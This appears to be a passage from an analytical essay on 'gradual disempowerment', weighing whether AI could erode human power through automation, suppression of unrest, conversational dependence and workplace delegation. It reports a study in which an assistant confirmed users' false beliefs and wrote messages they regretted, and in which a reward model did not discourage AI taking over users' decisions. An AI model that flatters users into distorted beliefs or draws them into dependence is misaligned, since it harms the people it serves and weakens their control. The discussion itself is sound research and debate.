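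Their account explains why frightened elites gave people the vote rather than just money. A government that promises higher spending during a riot can break the promise once the unrest ends. The right to vote lasts longer and lets people defend their gains when there is no unrest.

For example, suppose the poor can threaten a revolution in one year out of five, and the elite can pay them at most 10 in such a year. They get nothing in other years, so the concessions are worth at most 2 a year on average. A revolution would bring the poor 4 a year after allowing for the destruction, so they would reject the concessions and revolt. If the elite gives them the vote, they can secure 5 a year, so they accept and the elite avoids losing everything.

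If automated police cut the value of a revolution to 1, temporary concessions worth 2 are enough to keep the peace, so the elite no longer has to offer the vote. In this example, the elite loses its reason to share power even though the poor may be as useful at work as ever.

There is evidence that fear of unrest played a part in Britain's electoral reform. In the Swing riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers smashed threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. They found that voters were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831 where there had been more riots nearby. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. The rioters gained little from the Act, which mostly gave the vote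 to middle-class men, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884.

Other dates fit both explanations. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30. The state had just needed millions of them as soldiers and munitions workers, which supports Duvenaud. But revolution had broken out in Russia in 1917, which supports Acemoglu and Robinson. Both could easily be right, because a worker whom the state needs can also do more damage by refusing to work.

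The difference matters for AI because it changes what would have to happen before people lost power. If states share power because they need workers, automation alone could remove that reason, but if they share it because they fear revolt, someone must also be able to defeat one. A government could gain that ability without intending to. It might buy automated police to catch burglars, and ministers might notice only years later that no protest could threaten them. The strong form of claim B would then depend on whether they restored people's leverage or left things as they were.

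Workers, and later women, gained power through the vote, though it is less clear why. Many of them organised and fought for it, but competition between states may also have helped them without anyone intending it. If so, the same competition could also take power away unintentionally.

### Resistance creates sides

Jedlička objects that the gradual disempowerment scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Kulveit and his co-authors do consider a revolution, but they assume that a security apparatus strengthened by AI would prevent it. Jedlička thinks this treats people as onlookers, and he describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. The last two columns of the table show whether each mechanism would create opponents and how it would affect the pace.

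| Mechanism | What happens | Does it create opponents? | Effect on the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People act on what they believe AI is doing to them, whether or not they are right | Yes, once they decide whom to blame | Could slow it or speed it up |
| Mobilisation | People who lose work or autonomy organise, and those who live off AI organise against them | Yes, on both sides | Slows it, unless AI's defenders win |
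| Reactance | People who feel that a freedom is under threat try to restore it | Yes | Slows it |
| Attachment | People bond with AI companions or carers and come to defend them | Yes, by adding to AI's defenders | Speeds it up |
| Lock-in | Early choices about technology and rules become expensive to undo | Not by itself | Makes it harder to reverse |
| Divergence between countries | Different laws and institutions lead countries to adopt AI at different speeds | Not by itself | Slows it in some places |

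Mobilisation bears most directly on the objection. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of entrepreneurs and of workers whose livelihoods depend on AI companies, opposed by people who have lost their jobs or their independence. Before the two sides form, a company that automates may not know whom it is hurting, but its directors know once those people are marching outside its offices. If the directors then lobby for a ban on such marches, they are choosing to sideline people, and B and C become much more plausible.

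Resistance makes some culprits easier to identify, but the loyalists would not all be equally to blame. An electrician who votes for a new data centre because it pays her wages isn't plotting against anybody, while a minister who orders the arrest of peaceful protesters has made a decision that another minister might have refused.

The public can also blame the wrong people. Jedlička points out that whether AI caused a company's layoffs may matter less than whom the public holds responsible. An angry movement might attack an AI company for job losses caused by a manager's mistakes. So the public would probably find villains even in a purely structural process, and people's hatred of a group isn't evidence that the group caused the harm.

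Some resistance has already begun. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 American screenwriters' dispute, in which the union demanded rules on the use of AI. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise than earlier ones, because many are highly skilled professionals. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, had much less access to politics, and the direct effects of their revolt were often short-lived.

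Jedlička calls the largest version of this reaction a social singularity, a break in social life that people cause because they expect AI to pass some great threshold, whether or not it does. If enough people believe the prediction of disempowerment, they could prevent it from coming true. But he concedes that governments might suppress a revolt and so strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any such break.

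These concessions weaken his conclusion that a smooth slide is unlikely. A slide that included riots could still end in disempowerment, and Duvenaud's account includes governments that restrict protest because it has become dangerous to them. The critique works better against the claim that nobody would have to act deliberately. If millions of people resist, somebody has to decide how to respond, unless AI already makes those decisions.

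Differences between countries are another reason to doubt that a single worldwide loss of control will happen in the near term. Jedlička expects the European Union's welfare states to absorb job losses better than America, and China's Communist Party to keep tighter control over how companies deploy AI. The longer-term risk depends on whether countries that adopt AI slowly can still defend themselves against those that adopt it fast.

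### What people hand over in conversation

People may also give up influence without any conflict, by asking a machine what to do. *Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of this so far. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, had co-written the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. The team used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025, so that researchers didn't have to read private messages.

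One study of conversations with AI assistants defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Researchers can rarely see any of this in a transcript, so the study mostly measures the potential for it. For example, if an assistant confirms a user's belief in a government plot, the study rates the potential for distorted beliefs as severe. It separately counts conversations in which the user shows signs of having been affected, such as regret over a message the AI wrote.

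| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about society and culture, or about health | About 5% each |
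| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

The severe cases are rare, but at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The classifications are rough. More than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and couldn't tell what most users did afterwards, so the number of people affected may be higher.

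In most of the worrying conversations, users asked for what the AI gave them, such as a judgment on whether a partner was manipulative or a complete message to send, and they seldom pushed back. Some sent the message and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study found no sign that anyone had taken these decisions from users, who handed them over themselves, often while lonely or in distress.

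Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Ratings fell well below average when users had acted against their values, presumably because many regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, since people who don't know the AI has misled them have no reason to complain.

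This means that a company that trains its AI on what users like in the moment may reward answers that leave them worse off, even if nobody intends it. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, which was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts written to tempt an assistant into taking over a decision, the model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged doing so. So Anthropic doesn't seem to have been rewarding dependence on purpose, but it wasn't reliably preventing it either.

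Anthropic is an identifiable group that could gain, since satisfied users come back. The study gives no evidence that the company acted for this reason. But a developer that has read the published results and keeps rewarding the same behaviour can no longer say that it didn't foresee the harm.

The problem may also be growing. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. New models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or a different kind of user may have started leaving ratings.

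All of this falls far short of losing influence over society. Somebody who lets Claude write a break-up message can still vote, strike, or close the app and ask a friend. The study describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything it measured. The two would be connected if millions of people took their political opinions from a few AI systems in the same way, and the 5% rate for conversations about society and culture is a reason to watch for that. But that figure covers a range of subjects and measures only the potential for disempowerment, so it doesn't show that AI has changed how anyone votes.

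### What companies hand over at work

Choices at work are usually less personal, and managers often make them for other people. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes how more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing tried out generative AI between 2023 and 2025. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (October 2026) discussed these findings alongside the 2025 paper and described them as narrower evidence.

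At the companies Armstrong and Shah studied, the main change was that workers went from doing tasks to supervising them. At one hospital network, AI drafted replies to patients' messages and doctors edited them. Lawyers began to review documents that AI had already searched. Armstrong and Shah found no significant layoffs linked to AI at these companies. Hiring of junior software engineers had slowed, but Armstrong and Shah couldn't tell whether AI had caused this or employers were only acting on what they expected AI to do.

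Managers decided most of this, and they had choices. One insurer received more than 300 proposals for using AI in 2023 and turned about 30 of them into working tools, after a committee had checked them against its principles. A technology company let AI sort customers' questions but not write the answers, because it couldn't predict what the AI would say. Instead, an older program sent the same reply to every customer with the same type of question. Neither company acted as if keeping some control over AI would put it out of business.

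Competition still played a part. Many of these companies were long-established leaders in their industries, and they acted quickly because they feared that a newcomer with AI would overtake them. Some adopted official tools because they assumed their staff would use AI anyway. In some cases, nobody inside the company made the choice, because suppliers added AI features to software it already used.

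The employers acted for their own benefit, but they wanted faster work or better service, and workers often wanted the same. Doctors had been spending their evenings on paperwork, and many employees could decide how much to use the tools. It would be misleading to say that managers were taking power from these people, though some staff had new duties they hadn't asked for.

The study is weakest on the cases most relevant to the objection. The researchers often interviewed managers rather than the workers whose jobs had changed, and they did not cover graduates whom nobody hired. They studied large, established firms, while the companies most likely to replace everyone may be new ones. Google also funded part of the research. Although the absence of layoffs is good evidence of how these firms began using AI, it is therefore only a weak guide to where their industries will end up.

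Supervision can also become a formality. A doctor who has only ever approved an AI's notes may be slower to spot a bad one than a doctor who has written thousands. EconoTimes cites an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who warn that repeated requests for approval make people pay less attention and that long periods of automation can weaken the skills needed to supervise. If that happened across a hospital, doctors would lose real control of the notes while formally keeping it, even though no one had wanted to take it from them.

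Even then, the loss would concern medical notes, not the government of a country. The same people set each company's goals before and after, and the study describes no AI that decided what a company was for. It shows people delegating tasks while others kept the authority to stop it. Gradual disempowerment would require that authority to disappear too.

### How much control people have to lose

How much influence people could lose depends on how much they have now, and some sceptics think the gradual disempowerment argument overestimates that. One commenter doubted that even a large majority of citizens could make a company switch off a data centre today.

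In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002 with what people at different incomes wanted. After accounting for the views of wealthy people and organised interest groups, they estimated that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did.

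The estimate is easy to overstate. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reported that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of these policies. When they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more than half the time. Average citizens may therefore get much of what they want because richer people happen to want it too. That agreement might not last, and it doesn't give average citizens control over policy.

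Mowshowitz quotes the view that people close to AI development partly delude themselves about how much of the process they individually control, and even about who counts as the "we" that AI will supposedly serve. If so, Davidson's few dozen leaders start from a weaker position than he assumes.

If a small group already makes most of the important decisions, AI may only let it do so more openly. This supports the objection, because the change then looks like a concentration of power rather than a new kind of loss. But people who lose every vote can still have leverage. An unpopular government must keep hospitals staffed and persuade soldiers to obey, which limits what it can do to people whose opinions it ignores. Polls and voting records hardly measure this leverage, which is the kind of power AI threatens most directly.

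The proposed measures have a similar gap. According to EconoTimes, Kulveit and his co-authors want to track AI's share of economic output and new culture, how far companies rely on AI for their biggest decisions, and how widely policymakers and the legal system use it. These figures would measure how much AI does, but not whether citizens could still stop it or how often they could have stopped the people who did the same work before.
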